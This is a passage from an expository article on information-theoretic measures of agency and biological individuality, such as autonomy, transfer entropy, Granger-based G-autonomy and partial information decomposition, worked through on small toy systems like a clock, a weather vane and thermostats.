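# Measuring agency by information flow: autonomy, individuality, transfer entropy and empowerment

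## What does it take to score agency by information flow?

Information-theoretic measures of agency express, usually in bits, how far a physical system governs its own behaviour. They leave out goals, though people commonly recognise an agent by its pursuit of them. From how a system and its surroundings change from one moment to the next, a researcher computes how much of the system's next state follows from its present one, how much comes in from outside, or how much the system's actions affect what its sensors register later. Complex-systems scientists, theoretical biologists and artificial-life researchers have developed such measures under several names, including autonomy, informational closure, transfer entropy and empowerment.

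These measures have a practical purpose. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes identifying biological individuals by the information they carry forward in time. In its ideal case, visitors to an exoplanet would use a quantitative survey to pick out the individuals there, with very little prior idea of what form life takes. They could not rely on cell membranes, which may be only one of many ways to hold a system together. Biologists have the same problem on Earth. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, palaeontologists still debate whether the soft-bodied animals of the Ediacaran seafloor, more than half a billion years old, were single organisms or colonies, and where one fossil individual ends and the next begins.

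### The line between system and environment

Suppose the visitors' instruments deliver readings at regular intervals. Before they can compute anything, the visitors must divide the variables into two parts, a system S and an environment E. At each step the pair (S, E) gives way to a new pair (S', E'). Krakauer and colleagues describe this change with two update rules. The system's rule, φ, assigns a probability to every possible next state s' of the system, for each combination of present states s and e. The environment's rule, ψ, does the same for e'. The probability of the next pair is the product of the two:

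P(s', e' | s, e) = φ(e, s; s') · ψ(s, e; e')

This form assumes that the next states depend only on the present pair, not on earlier history. It also assumes that S' and E' do not affect each other within a single step, so any influence between them has to pass through the present states. If φ gives the same probabilities for every e, the environment has no effect on the system. Likewise, if ψ gives the same probabilities for every s, the system has no effect on the environment.

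Every measure assumes a boundary between S and E, which the data do not supply. A thermostat's thermometer, for example, could belong to S, with the switch, or to E, with the air whose temperature it tracks. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) faced a similar question with small evolved neural networks. She used the networks' sensors to stand in for the environment because the environment sets them directly, which is a reasonable choice but not the only possible one. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues started from the distinction between S and E in a working paper later published as *Autonomy* (2008), but by the end of their analysis they doubted what they called the "seemingly innocent" line between the two.

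Krakauer and colleagues concede that a researcher cannot know the right variables or time scale in advance. They expect an algorithm to try many partitions and keep those that score well, but they leave that algorithm to future work. Time scale alone can change a result completely. For example, a lamp that alternates between on and off at every step looks permanently lit to an observer who checks it every second step. The forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* raises two further difficulties. No fixed set of raw variables stays inside an agent that moves, and every real boundary leaks information, as it must for the agent to learn anything from its surroundings.

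### Entropy and information, with coins

With the line drawn, the visitors can count how often each state occurs and turn the frequencies into probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable X is before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, since it always lands heads. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

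Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, for someone who knows X. Say that someone tosses a fair coin and a clerk writes down the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before reading the note, a reader is uncertain by 1 bit. Afterwards the reader is uncertain only about whether the clerk slipped, and an error rate of 0.1 carries 0.469 bits of uncertainty, the same as the bent coin. The note therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the toss. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives the same value, rounded to 0.53, as the capacity of a channel that flips one bit in ten, that is, the highest rate at which anyone can send messages through it with as few errors as they like. It may look low for a note that is right 90 per cent of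 the time, but the reader does not know which notes are the wrong ones.

Mutual information is symmetric. The toss gives exactly as much information about the note as the note gives about the toss, so the number alone doesn't show which produced the other.

Conditional mutual information measures what X adds about Z for someone who already knows Y:

I(X; Z | Y) = H(Z | Y) − H(Z | X, Y)

Knowing Y can reduce or increase the contribution of X. Suppose two clerks record the same fair coin toss without error. Each note gives 1 bit about the other, but for someone who saw the coin land, neither note adds anything about the other, so the conditional value is 0. Now suppose a lamp lights up when two separate fair coins land differently. The first coin alone gives no information about the lamp, because the lamp is lit half the time whichever way that coin falls. For someone who has seen the second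 coin, the first coin determines whether the lamp is lit, so it adds 1 bit.

The chain rule ties these quantities together. What X and Y jointly tell about Z equals what X tells alone plus what Y adds to it, and the sum comes out the same with X and Y exchanged:

I(X, Y; Z) = I(X; Z) + I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; Z) + I(X; Z | Y)

Suppose two clerks each write down the result of the same coin toss. The one bit of information in the first clerk's note can be credited entirely to the coin or entirely to the second clerk's note, and the arithmetic permits both. Similarly, when information about a system's next state is divided between the system and its environment, the amount credited to the system depends on which is credited first.

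### Observing a variable and setting it

You can learn what is written on the second clerk's note by reading the first, but replacing the first note's content with its opposite leaves the second unchanged. The two notes share a bit of information because the same coin toss determined both, and neither affects the other.

Judea Pearl writes the crossing-out as do(X = x) in his theory of causation. As *Directed Information* (2026) explains, the operation replaces the mechanism that normally produces X with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Observational quantities describe how a process runs by itself, while interventional quantities describe what happens after someone sets a variable from outside. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) argue that researchers had confused the two. They point out that whether knowing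 a source helps to predict a destination is a separate question from whether changing the source alters the destination.

Lizier and Prokopenko's test case was a cellular automaton, a row of two-state cells that all update at once, each based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They used rule 54, under which most of the row settles into a repeating background, with structures called gliders travelling across it. They measured how much a cell's left-hand neighbour adds to a prediction based on the cell's own last 16 states. The average was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits with the right-hand neighbour taken into account. They measured causal effect with information flow, an interventional measure that Ay and Polani defined in *Information flows in causal networks* (2008). *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes this measure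 as the mutual information between source and destination when the experimenter randomises the source and holds the background variables at set values. The information flow was 0.523 bits.

The gap is clearest in the repeating background. A cell there follows a cycle of up to four steps, so its own past predicts its next state almost perfectly and the neighbour's state adds almost nothing to the prediction. But a two-state cell could not sustain a four-step cycle alone. It depends on its neighbours throughout, and changing a neighbour's state would change the cell's next state. This is the reverse of the example of the two clerks, where there is a correlation but no effect.

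Feedback also makes observing a variable different from intervening on it. *Directed Information* quantifies this difference for a series of inputs X and a series of outputs Y. The mutual information between X and Y equals the flow from X to Y plus the flow from earlier outputs back into X. This return flow equals the average gap between conditioning on X and intervening on it. A system that acts on its environment and then senses the result has this kind of feedback.

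Observing a system and setting its states by hand each have drawbacks. Observed values depend on the system's surroundings, so Albantakis does not count them as properties of the agent itself. If the wind never turns, for example, a weather vane's entropy is 0, and so is every mutual information involving it, even though the vane can still swing freely. A running system may also never enter some of its states. An experimenter can put it in those states by hand, but must then decide how often to set each value, and the result depends on that decision. Albantakis describes two causal measures of self-determination that differ in this choice: in one, all states are set equally often, and in the other, they are set as often as they occur in normal running.

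*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises a deeper objection to interventional measures. An intervention perturbs the system, so it is unclear how far such a measure describes the flows in an undisturbed system. This problem remains even when the rules are known exactly, because the measure may still average over combinations of states that the system never produces on its own.

The visitors may not need to touch anything. Krakauer and colleagues note that both update rules follow from the statistics of the process, because the frequency of s' after a given pair (s, e) is the value of φ for that pair. From these rules, the visitors can calculate what would happen if they set S or E to some value. The calculation covers only the pairs that appear in the record, and it goes wrong if a hidden third variable drives both parts, as the coin drives both notes.

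### Five one-bit systems

The five systems below are invented examples for comparing the measures, and all figures computed on them are illustrative. The systems are small enough to check by hand. S and E each hold one bit. "Not" swaps 0 and 1, and "S xor E" is 1 when S and E differ and 0 otherwise.

| System | Rule for the system | Rule for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | S' = not S | E' is a fair coin |
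| Weather vane | S' = E | E' = E with probability 0.9 |
| Toggle | S' = S xor E | E' is a fair coin |
| Fixed thermostat | S' = not E | E' = S with probability 0.9 |
| Re-tuning thermostat | S' = not E; after a swap of the heater for a cooler, S' = E | E' = S with probability 0.9, as long as the heater is in place |

The clock alternates between 0 and 1, its environment is a series of coin tosses, and neither affects the other. The weather vane shows the wind's direction one step ago, and the wind has two possible directions. The toggle is a lamp with a push button. E = 1 means the button is pressed, which switches the lamp from off to on or from on to off.

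For the thermostats, E = 1 means that the room is hot and S = 1 means that the heater is on. A hot room switches the heater off, and a heater that is on makes the room hot at the next step, nine times in ten. These thermostats are crude because each reaction comes a step late. Without the noise, the room would alternate forever between two cold steps and two hot steps.

In the long run, both bits of every system are 1 half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit and the scores are on the same scale. The error rate is 0.1, the same as the clerk's. The present wind carries 0.531 bits of information about the next wind, and the heater's state carries the same amount about the next temperature.

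The vane also shows the difference between observing a variable and setting it. It points to the wind direction of one step ago, so the next wind direction matches the vane with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observer who sees only the vane therefore has 0.320 bits of information about the next wind direction. Turning the vane by hand has no effect on the wind, so the interventional value is 0.

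Krakauer and colleagues also test their measures on a system this small, made of two binary units. In their formula, one number sets how strongly the system's next state depends on its present state, a second how strongly it depends on the environment, and a third how strongly it depends on the combination of both. If one of these numbers is very large, positive or negative, and the others are zero, the formula becomes the rule of the clock, the vane, the toggle or the fixed thermostat.

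Hardly anyone would call the clock an agent, although nothing outside it affects what it does next. If a test ranks it high or low, the ranking should depend on more than its isolation. The vane's readings are fairly steady over time, but that steadiness comes from the wind, so a test should not credit it to the vane. With the toggle, neither the lamp's current state nor the button alone gives any information about the lamp's next state, but together they determine it completely. A test therefore needs a way to handle a contribution that exists only in combination. Maxwell Ramstead, a researcher whom Quanta Magazine interviewed about the theory of Krakauer and his colleagues, says a measure should also distinguish living things from things like hurricanes, and he does not think theirs does so yet.

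The two thermostats are the hardest pair to tell apart. As long as the heater stays in place, they follow the same rules, so records of their behavior have the same statistics, however long the records are. Setting S or E by hand doesn't distinguish them either, because it leaves the link from heater to room unchanged. They behave differently only when someone changes that link. If a cooler replaces the heater, S = 1 makes the room cold nine times in ten. The fixed thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which now keeps it cold, while the re-tuning thermostat switches it on when the room is hot. A test can distinguish them only by using what each would do after the swap. Anyone who scores them alike must explain why that difference doesn't matter for agency.

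## How much of its own next state does a system determine?

The most direct way to score self-determination is to check how well a system's present state predicts its next one. This self-prediction, A*, is the mutual information between the two states:

A* = I(S'; S)

For the clock, A* is 1 bit, because if it is at 0 now, it will certainly be at 1 next. For the toggle, A* is 0, because the lamp's present state doesn't help predict its next state unless the button's state is also known. Both thermostats also score 0. The heater's next state depends only on the room's present temperature, and because the heater and room each react a step late, the heater's present state gives no information about that temperature.

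The weather vane scores 0.531 bits entirely because the wind is steady. A faulty clock that sticks one time in ten and otherwise swaps 0 and 1 also has a self-prediction of 0.531 bits, but the clock produces its next state from its present one. A* alone therefore cannot distinguish the clock from the vane.

### Subtracting what the environment already predicts

In *Autonomy*, Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost made what they called a "tentative proposal" for a measure that can. They kept the mutual information between successive states but computed it for an observer who already knows the history of the environment. Let E⁽ᵐ⁾ stand for the last m states of the environment, including the present one. In the form that Albantakis gives, the measure is a difference between two entropies:

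A_m = H(S' | E⁽ᵐ⁾) − H(S' | S, E⁽ᵐ⁾)

With m = 1, this is the conditional autonomy A = I(S'; S | E). The original numbering starts at 0, so A₁ here is the original A₀.

H(S' | E⁽ᵐ⁾) is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains for someone who has watched only the environment. Bertschinger and his co-authors call it non-heteronomy, where heteronomy means government from outside. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) connects non-heteronomy with action. If two possible entities could meet the same state of the environment and move to different next states, the environment does not determine what happens next, and H(S' | E) is greater than 0. The more entities act in this sense at a given moment, the higher the non-heteronomy can be.

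Non-heteronomy would be a poor measure of autonomy by itself, because randomness produces it too. If a system takes a fresh random value at every step, regardless of its state or environment, someone who watches the environment is uncertain about the next value by 1 bit. Learning the system's present state doesn't help, so H(S' | S, E⁽ᵐ⁾) is also 1 bit, and the difference, A_m, is 0. The faulty clock still scores 0.531 bits, because its occasional sticking accounts for only 0.469 bits of irreducible uncertainty. A fully deterministic system has no irreducible uncertainty, so its A_m equals its non-heteronomy.

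| System | A* (bits) | A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 |
| Weather vane | 0.531 | 0 |
| Toggle | 0 | 1 |
| Thermostat, either kind | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on the environment reduces the vane's score to zero, because the present wind already determines where the vane will point next, but it doesn't change the clock's score.

The toggle's score rises from 0 to 1, since an observer who already knows the button's state can predict the lamp's next state from its present one. The same bit would be credited to the button if the observer knew the lamp's state first, so assigning it to the lamp is only a convention. Krakauer and colleagues give this rule, the logical function xor, as the standard example of a system whose A* is lower than its A. *Autonomy* therefore recommends the conditional measure only where system and environment do not combine in this way. A partial information decomposition,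 which splits the total into shared, unique and joint parts, would classify the toggle's bit as joint.

### Memory, and a stone

A longer history can lower the score but never raise it. Given S and E, earlier states of the environment add no information about S', so H(S' | S, E⁽ᵐ⁾) is the same for every m. But H(S' | E⁽ᵐ⁾) cannot increase, and may decrease, as the observer learns more about the past.

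Suppose the vane stores the last two wind directions instead of one. Its next state will consist of the present direction and the one before it. With m = 1, the observer knows the present direction but is uncertain about the earlier one by 0.469 bits, which is the vane's score. With m = 2, the observer knows both directions, and the score is 0. If the vane stored 100 directions, it would score 99 × 0.469 bits, or about 46 bits, with m = 1, and the score would not reach 0 until m = 100. The toggle's score stays at 1 bit for every m, because the observer can tell from recent button presses how often the lamp changed, but not whether it was on or off to begin with.

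In a 2009 research report also titled *Autonomy*, Bertschinger measures simple systems and shows that autonomy and memory are closely related. It is less clear whether a memory of the environment should count toward autonomy, and Albantakis treats this as an open question. There is a good case for counting it. A squirrel that remembers where it buried its nuts depends less on its present surroundings than one that has to search by smell, and a measure with a long enough history would not count that toward its autonomy. With a short history, though, the vane with the 100-entry logbook scores 45 bits higher than the clock, even though it only keeps records.

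A stone raises a similar problem, since its state never changes. Suppose one face of a stone is painted, and S is 1 if that face is up and 0 if it is down. The rule is S' = S. A researcher who follows a single stone for a year finds the same value every time, so the stone's entropy is 0, and so are A* and A. Another researcher looks twice at each of a thousand stones, half of them with the painted face up. The first look predicts the second perfectly, and the two states are equally common, so both measures are 1 bit.

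Both researchers' arithmetic is correct, but one took the probabilities from how often a stone is in each state over time, and the other from how many stones are in each state at once. The pattern is reversed for clocks that all run in step. A single clock's record gives 1 bit, while a thousand synchronised clocks score 0 because they all show the same value at any given tick.

For a researcher interested in heredity, the ensemble may be the better choice. A lineage whose genes never changed would have no entropy in its own record, even though each generation passed its genes on faithfully. That fidelity can be detected only by comparing the lineage with others that have different genes. With the ensemble, however, a motionless stone also gets the top score. Krakauer and colleagues recognize that physical persistence is not enough, and they want an individual to have some error-correcting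 property, such as homeostasis, in which mechanisms monitor internal states and keep deviations small. They say this self-preserving quality usefully separates biological phenomena from physical ones. A stone does not right itself when someone turns it over. But A* and A contain no term for error correction, so a researcher would have to test for it separately.

### The regression form: G-autonomy

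Estimating these entropies from data is easy for one-bit systems but hard for systems with many continuous variables. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) proposes a measure that needs only linear regression. It builds on Granger causality, an idea from econometrics in which one series "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. Seth's measure, G-autonomy, applies this idea to a system's own past. It is high if that past improves predictions of the system's future beyond what the environment's past allows.

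A researcher fits two regressions to the same data. One leaves out the system's own past:

S_t = Σ bᵢ E_{t−i} + u_t

The other includes it:

S_t = Σ aᵢ S_{t−i} + Σ cᵢ E_{t−i} + v_t

The u and v are prediction errors. G-autonomy compares their variances:

G = ln( var(u) / var(v) )

If the system's past doesn't improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and G is 0. Pure noise therefore scores zero here as well. A quantity might instead keep 90 per cent of its deviation from the average at each step, receive fresh noise, and have no connection with its environment. Predicting it without its past then gives an error variance 1/(1 − 0.9²), or 5.26, times as large as predicting it with its past, so G is 1.66. If the quantity keeps only half of its deviation, G falls to 0.29.

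G closely resembles A_m. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy, the information that a source adds about a target's next state, if the variables are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. The same reasoning applies to autonomy. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on the logarithm of its variance, so the difference between two such entropies is half the logarithm of a ratio of variances. For Gaussian data, G is therefore twice the conditional mutual information between a system's next state and its own past, measured in natural units instead of bits. For systems with several variables, Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) suggested reformulating the measure as part of a multivariate version of Granger causality that uses the generalised variance,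 a single number that takes account of correlations among the errors.

Outside the Gaussian case, the two forms can disagree completely. In the toggle, neither the lamp nor the button correlates with the lamp's next state, so a linear fit gives a G of 0, while A is 1 bit. G also fails for perfectly regular systems. Including the clock's past reduces the prediction error to zero, which makes G infinite. For the vane, the wind alone already gives perfect predictions, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015) notes that the mutual information between successive states of a deterministic system similarly diverges when the variables are continuous. A little randomness in the system avoids these infinite and undefined values. For example, a vane that occasionally slipped at random would have a G of 0, in agreement with A.

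Seth tried his measures on two simulations. He used a flocking model to study emergence, for which he defined a companion measure, G-emergence. It is high when a process both depends on its underlying parts and is autonomous from them. A flock's overall movement is a natural candidate, because it comes entirely from the birds but may also partly determine its own next state. He used a predation model to study autonomy and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it.

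That result is encouraging for the measure, but it has more than one possible explanation. If an agent's movements became smoother during evolution, they would be easier to predict from its own past, and its G would rise even if it made no more of its own decisions than before. Predators and prey also affect each other. If a predator's approach makes the prey turn and the predator then follows, part of the predator's influence on its own future passes through the prey. Treating the prey's past as external information removes that part from the score.

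### Systems that act on their environment

Conditioning on the environment is safe as long as the system cannot influence it. The vane has no effect on the wind, so any correlation between them must come from the wind, and subtracting it removes nothing that the vane contributed. *Autonomy* recommends A_m for cases like this.

At the other extreme, a system fully controls its environment. Suppose the clock's whole environment is a dial that copies the clock's state one step late, so that E' = S. Because the clock alternates, its next state is the same as its previous state, which the dial now shows. An observer can therefore predict the clock from the dial alone. H(S' | E) is 0, and the clock's conditional autonomy drops from 1 bit to 0, even though the dial has no effect on the clock. Here the observer should ignore the environment's history and use A*, which remains at 1 bit. Krakauer and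 colleagues likewise expect A* to be high for a system that controls its environment and can thereby determine its own next state.

The choice between the two measures thus depends on whether the system controls the environment or the environment controls the system, which can't be determined from the scores. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost defined causal versions of both measures for cases where the researcher knows how system and environment act on each other. To compute the causal version of A*, an experimenter sets S by hand, choosing each value as often as it occurs in normal running, then lets the process run for one step and records S'. Turning the vane by hand makes no difference to where it points next, so its A* falls from 0.531 bits to 0. The faulty clock had the same observational score, but its causal score is still 0.531 bits. For the clock with the dial, an experimenter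 who sets the dial and the clock separately finds that the dial has no influence, and the causal version of A returns to a full bit.

Intervention does not separate the lamp's contribution from the button's in the toggle. An experimenter who sets both will confirm that the next state depends on the two in combination, and *Autonomy* concedes that in such cases causation cannot be attributed to either one alone.

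The stone's score depends on how often the experimenter turns it over. If a stone has always shown 0, setting each state as often as it normally occurs means never turning the stone over, and the score remains 0. Effective information is the measure in Albantakis's comparison that sets all states equally often. Under it, the stone starts with its painted face up half the time and stays as it was placed, so it scores 1 bit. Albantakis also computed a version of A_m with equal frequencies for her evolved networks, to remove any dependence on how the environment behaves.

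With equal frequencies, the error correction that Krakauer and colleagues want in an individual can lower its score. Three separate stones score 3 bits. Another system could hold three copies of one bit, with a mechanism that compares them at every step and resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. Unlike the stones, this system recovers when any single copy is disturbed. But it scores only 1 bit, because the mechanism always leaves it at all zeros or all ones, erasing the other two bits of information in the starting state.

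### The dilemma of mutual influence

Most organisms fall between the vane and the clock with its dial, since they both act on their surroundings and react to them. The thermostats are the smallest example of this two-way interaction. Over one step, they score 0 on both measures. Intervening does not change these scores, because switching the heater by hand does not affect what it does at the next step.

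Over two steps, the heater's present state does help predict its future state. If the heater is on now, the room will be hot at the next step with probability 0.9, and a hot room switches the heater off one step later. The heater's state two steps from now, S'', is therefore the opposite of its present state, S, with probability 0.9, and I(S''; S) is 0.531 bits. This information passes through the room, so an observer who also knows E', the room's temperature at the step in between, can work out S'' from E' alone. The heater's present state then adds nothing, and the score is 0.

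There are good reasons for either answer. The case for 0.531 is that the heater does influence itself. The vane also predicts itself over two steps, with 0.320 bits, but that figure falls to 0 if someone turns the vane by hand. The thermostat's 0.531 bits remain when someone sets the heater by hand, because changing the heater changes the room's temperature, which then changes the heater. The case for 0 is that the room's temperature completely determines what the heater does at every step. If someone kept the room hot with a stove, the heater would stay off from the next step on, whatever state it was first put in.

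*Autonomy* presents the causal measure as a way to resolve the ambiguity about which side produced a correlation, and it does so in the comparison of vane and thermostat. But the experimenter must still decide whether to let the room respond or hold it still. The result is 0.531 bits if the room responds, which treats it as the means by which the heater regulates itself, and 0 if the room is held still, which treats it as an outside influence. In their earlier working paper, Ay and colleagues called this the attribution of control, meaning responsibility for observed effects, and connected it with their doubts about the line between system and environment.

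The thermostat's record supports those doubts. Predictive information, the mutual information between a process's whole past and its whole future, is a natural measure of everything the process carries forward. *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* explains that it is also a lower bound on the information that an optimal prediction requires. In the heater's record, each state predicts the state two steps later, so the even-numbered and odd-numbered steps form two independent series. Each has 0.531 bits of predictive information, for a total of 1.062 bits. The heater can hold only one bit, so some of the information must be in the room, which stores the effect of the heater's previous state until the heater reacts to it.

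One response is to count the room as part of the system, which raises the score from the heater's 0 to 1.531 bits. The heater and room together have 2 bits of entropy, and only the 0.469 bits due to noise in the heating can't be predicted from their present joint state. But Krakauer and colleagues show that moving a variable from the environment into the system can never lower A* or A. Anyone could therefore raise the score by drawing a larger boundary, so a high score is not by itself evidence that the boundary is in the right place.

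Bertschinger's *Autonomy and closure* pairs autonomy with informational closure, the condition in which the environment adds nothing to what the system's present state already predicts about its next state. Any predictable part of the next state that does not follow from the present state must come from the environment, so the environment's contribution approaches 0 as the present state comes to account for everything predictable. Of the vane's one bit, 0.531 comes from its own present state and 0.469 from the environment, whereas the environment adds nothing for the heater and room taken together.

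Several of the test cases in *Autonomy* have boundaries that are hard to draw. Besides simple automata, the paper evaluates an agent moving in space, a model of autopoiesis, and gliders in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Autopoiesis is the continual self-production that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela considered characteristic of living things. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell along a diagonal. Because a glider soon leaves any fixed set of cells, S has to move with it, and the researcher must identify the glider as an individual before computing its autonomy. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses the Game of Life to compare how much a system and its environment each influence the system's future.

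## Can information flow show where an individual begins and ends?

A researcher has to pick out a glider, a bacterium or an ant colony before computing its autonomy. Krakauer and colleagues try to do the reverse, using the scores to find the individuals. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its future and keeps its integrity over time. If a system passes on close to the maximum possible amount of information, they take that as evidence that it is an individual. This maximum equals the system's own entropy, so the clock reaches it by passing on 1 bit out of 1.

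They also assume that individuality comes in degrees, that it can occur at any level of organisation, and that one individual can contain others. These assumptions cover cases where the usual criteria give awkward answers. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts. A virus has genes for only a small fraction of the proteins needed to make another virus and relies on its host for the rest, but it too keeps an identity over time. Because one individual can contain others, what counts as the environment depends on which candidate is being considered. The rest of the cell is part of the environment when the candidate is an organelle, but part of the system when the candidate is the whole cell.

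### Two ways to divide a prediction

Together, the present states of system and environment give I(S,E; S') bits about the system's next state. The chain rule divides this total in two ways:

I(S,E; S') = I(S'; S) + I(S'; E | S)

I(S,E; S') = I(S'; E) + I(S'; S | E)

The first line counts the system's contribution before the environment's, and the second reverses the order. The weather vane's one bit splits into 0.531 for the vane and 0.469 for the wind under the first line, but all of it goes to the wind under the second.

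Krakauer and colleagues associate three of these four terms with forms of individuality. I(S';S), or A*, measures organismal individuality; I(S';S|E), or A, measures colonial individuality; and I(S';E|S), the transfer entropy T(E→S), measures environmentally determined individuality.

Krakauer gave Quanta Magazine examples of each form. The organismal measure would pick out humans, other mammals and birds. An ant colony or a spiderweb is colonial, because its surroundings partly maintain it but it also keeps some structure of its own. A tornado belongs to the third form, since it dissipates when the temperature and moisture change. Krakauer thinks the first life on Earth was probably like this too.

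The one-bit systems fit these descriptions less well. The thermostat scores 0 as an organism, 0 as a colony and 1 bit for environmental determination, which groups it with the tornado. Yet Krakauer and colleagues describe colonial individuals as using regulatory mechanisms to adapt through constant interaction with their surroundings, and a thermostat is about the simplest regulator possible. The score does not capture this regulation because it covers only one step.

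If an observer looked only at every second step, the heater would be classified as organismal instead of wholly environmentally determined. The room's present temperature has no effect on the heater's state two steps later, so at that time scale the heater behaves exactly like the faulty clock, with A* and A both at 0.531 bits and T(E→S) at 0.

### Shared, unique and synergistic information

The two splits differ because the chain rule cannot separate information that both sources provide from information that only one provides. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition to make this distinction. With two sources, it divides their information about a target into four parts: one that the sources share, one unique to each source, and a synergistic part available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape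 of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. The information is shared if both letters contain the same message, and synergistic if one contains an encrypted message and the other contains instructions for decrypting it, because neither is any use alone.

Applied to a system and its environment, the four parts add up as follows:

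A* = shared + unique to the system

A = synergistic + unique to the system

T(E→S) = synergistic + unique to the environment

I(S'; E) = shared + unique to the environment

Krakauer and colleagues interpret the shared part as adaptive information, which a system has acquired about its environment through evolution or learning. They interpret the unique parts as memory held by either the system or the environment, and the synergistic part as regulatory information. A well-adapted organism would then have a high A* because it shares much information with its environment and also holds much private information. Subtracting A from A* leaves the shared part minus the synergistic part, and they call this difference non-trivial informational closure.

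These four equations don't determine the four parts, because any three of them imply the fourth. Researchers therefore have to define one part separately, and Williams and Beer chose the shared part. For each possible outcome of the target, they took the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide about that outcome, and then averaged over the outcomes. Other researchers soon objected to this definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best.

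The five test systems avoid this dispute, provided that no part can be negative. The vane's A is 0, so its synergistic part and its unique part must both be 0. Its A* of 0.531 bits must then be entirely shared, and its T(E→S) of 0.469 bits must be unique to the wind. For the toggle, neither the lamp nor the button predicts anything alone, which rules out every part except the synergistic one. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

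| System | Unique to the system | Shared | Synergistic | Unique to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather vane | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Toggle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermostat, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proviso matters because, according to Liardi and colleagues, some versions allow negative parts, which are interpreted as misinformation about the target. The equations alone would allow the toggle to have 0.5 bits of shared information, −0.5 bits unique to each side, and 1.5 bits of synergistic information.

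For slightly larger systems, the result can depend on the choice of definition even when no part is negative. Suppose someone mounts a clock and a weather vane on one board, in a wind that changes at random, and treats the board as the system. Its next state is two bits, one determined by the clock and the other by the wind. Intuitively, one bit is unique to the board and one to the wind. Williams and Beer's definition instead makes one bit shared and one synergistic, because each source provides one bit about every outcome, even though they are different bits. According to Liardi and colleagues, this was one of the first objections to the definition. If the shared bit were read as adaptive information, it would mean that the board had adapted to the wind, even though the wind changes at random.

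There may never be a definition that satisfies everyone. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three properties cannot all hold together. Each extends a basic property of ordinary information theory, and one is that no part is negative. Some of the other conflicts in the paper arise for any fixed number of sources, three or more, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat, say, the weather and the predators as separate parts of an environment.

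The dispute does not change the three scores. For the board, A*, A and T(E→S) are each 1 bit under every definition. Only their interpretation depends on the decomposition, which Krakauer and colleagues say they use as a conceptual aid, without committing to one version.

### The two-unit model

To show how the three scores behave, they computed them for a system and an environment of one unit each. Each unit is at −1 or +1, and both update at the same time. The probability that the system moves to s' is

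φ(e, s; s') = 1 / (1 + exp(−2s'(δ + αs + βe + γse)))

Here α, β and γ weight the system's own state, the environment's state and the two in combination, and the constant δ can bias the system towards one state. The environment follows the same kind of formula, with its own parameters.

Krakauer and colleagues varied α, β and γ for the system in two kinds of environment. In one, the environment takes a random value at every step. In the other, its coupling to its own past is 2, so that it keeps its present state with probability 0.982. The system does not influence the environment in either case, so the results do not test their expectation that A* will be high for a system that controls its environment.

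In the random environment with γ at 0, they report that the organismal and colonial scores show up most clearly at high α and β, where the two become indistinguishable and represent information unique to the system. The formula shows that the scores converge only when α outweighs β. If α is very large and β is 0, the system always keeps its state, and both scores are 1 bit. If α and β are equally large, the system keeps its state when the environment agrees with it and switches with probability 1/2 when it doesn't. A* then falls to 0.189 bits and A to 0.311.

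As γ rises, the colonial and organismal scores diverge. The colonial score is highest where α and β are low, while the organismal score persists only where α is high. Environmental determination becomes almost indistinguishable from the colonial score, since both include the synergistic part. When γ is large and the other parameters are zero, the system follows the same kind of rule as the toggle, and A and T(E→S) are both 1 bit.

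A large γ can also reduce the system's entropy. For example, if all three parameters are 5, a system at −1 almost never leaves that state, while a system at +1 switches to −1 about half the time. The system therefore soon settles at −1, and all its scores fall close to 0.

In the steady environment, when γ is low and β is strong, A* is high while A and T(E→S) are low. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the system can adapt to this environment, and that it has internalised information that flowed in from outside when the environment was random. But A* can also be high and T(E→S) low when the system only copies the environment, as it does when β is very large and α and γ are 0. For this system, A* is 0 and T(E→S) is 1 bit in the random environment, while in the steady one A* is 0.870 bits and T(E→S) is 0.130 bits. The system follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes only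 from the steadier environment.

### Association and cause

Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, objects to the measures for this reason. Mutual information measures association, but he argues that propagating information is causal, so an individual's earlier states must help cause its later ones. If outside factors passively rebuild something at every step, he calls it a reconstructed entity and does not count it as an individual. His example is a system whose environment fully determines both its own next state and the system's. The weather vane is such a case because its A* comes entirely from the wind.

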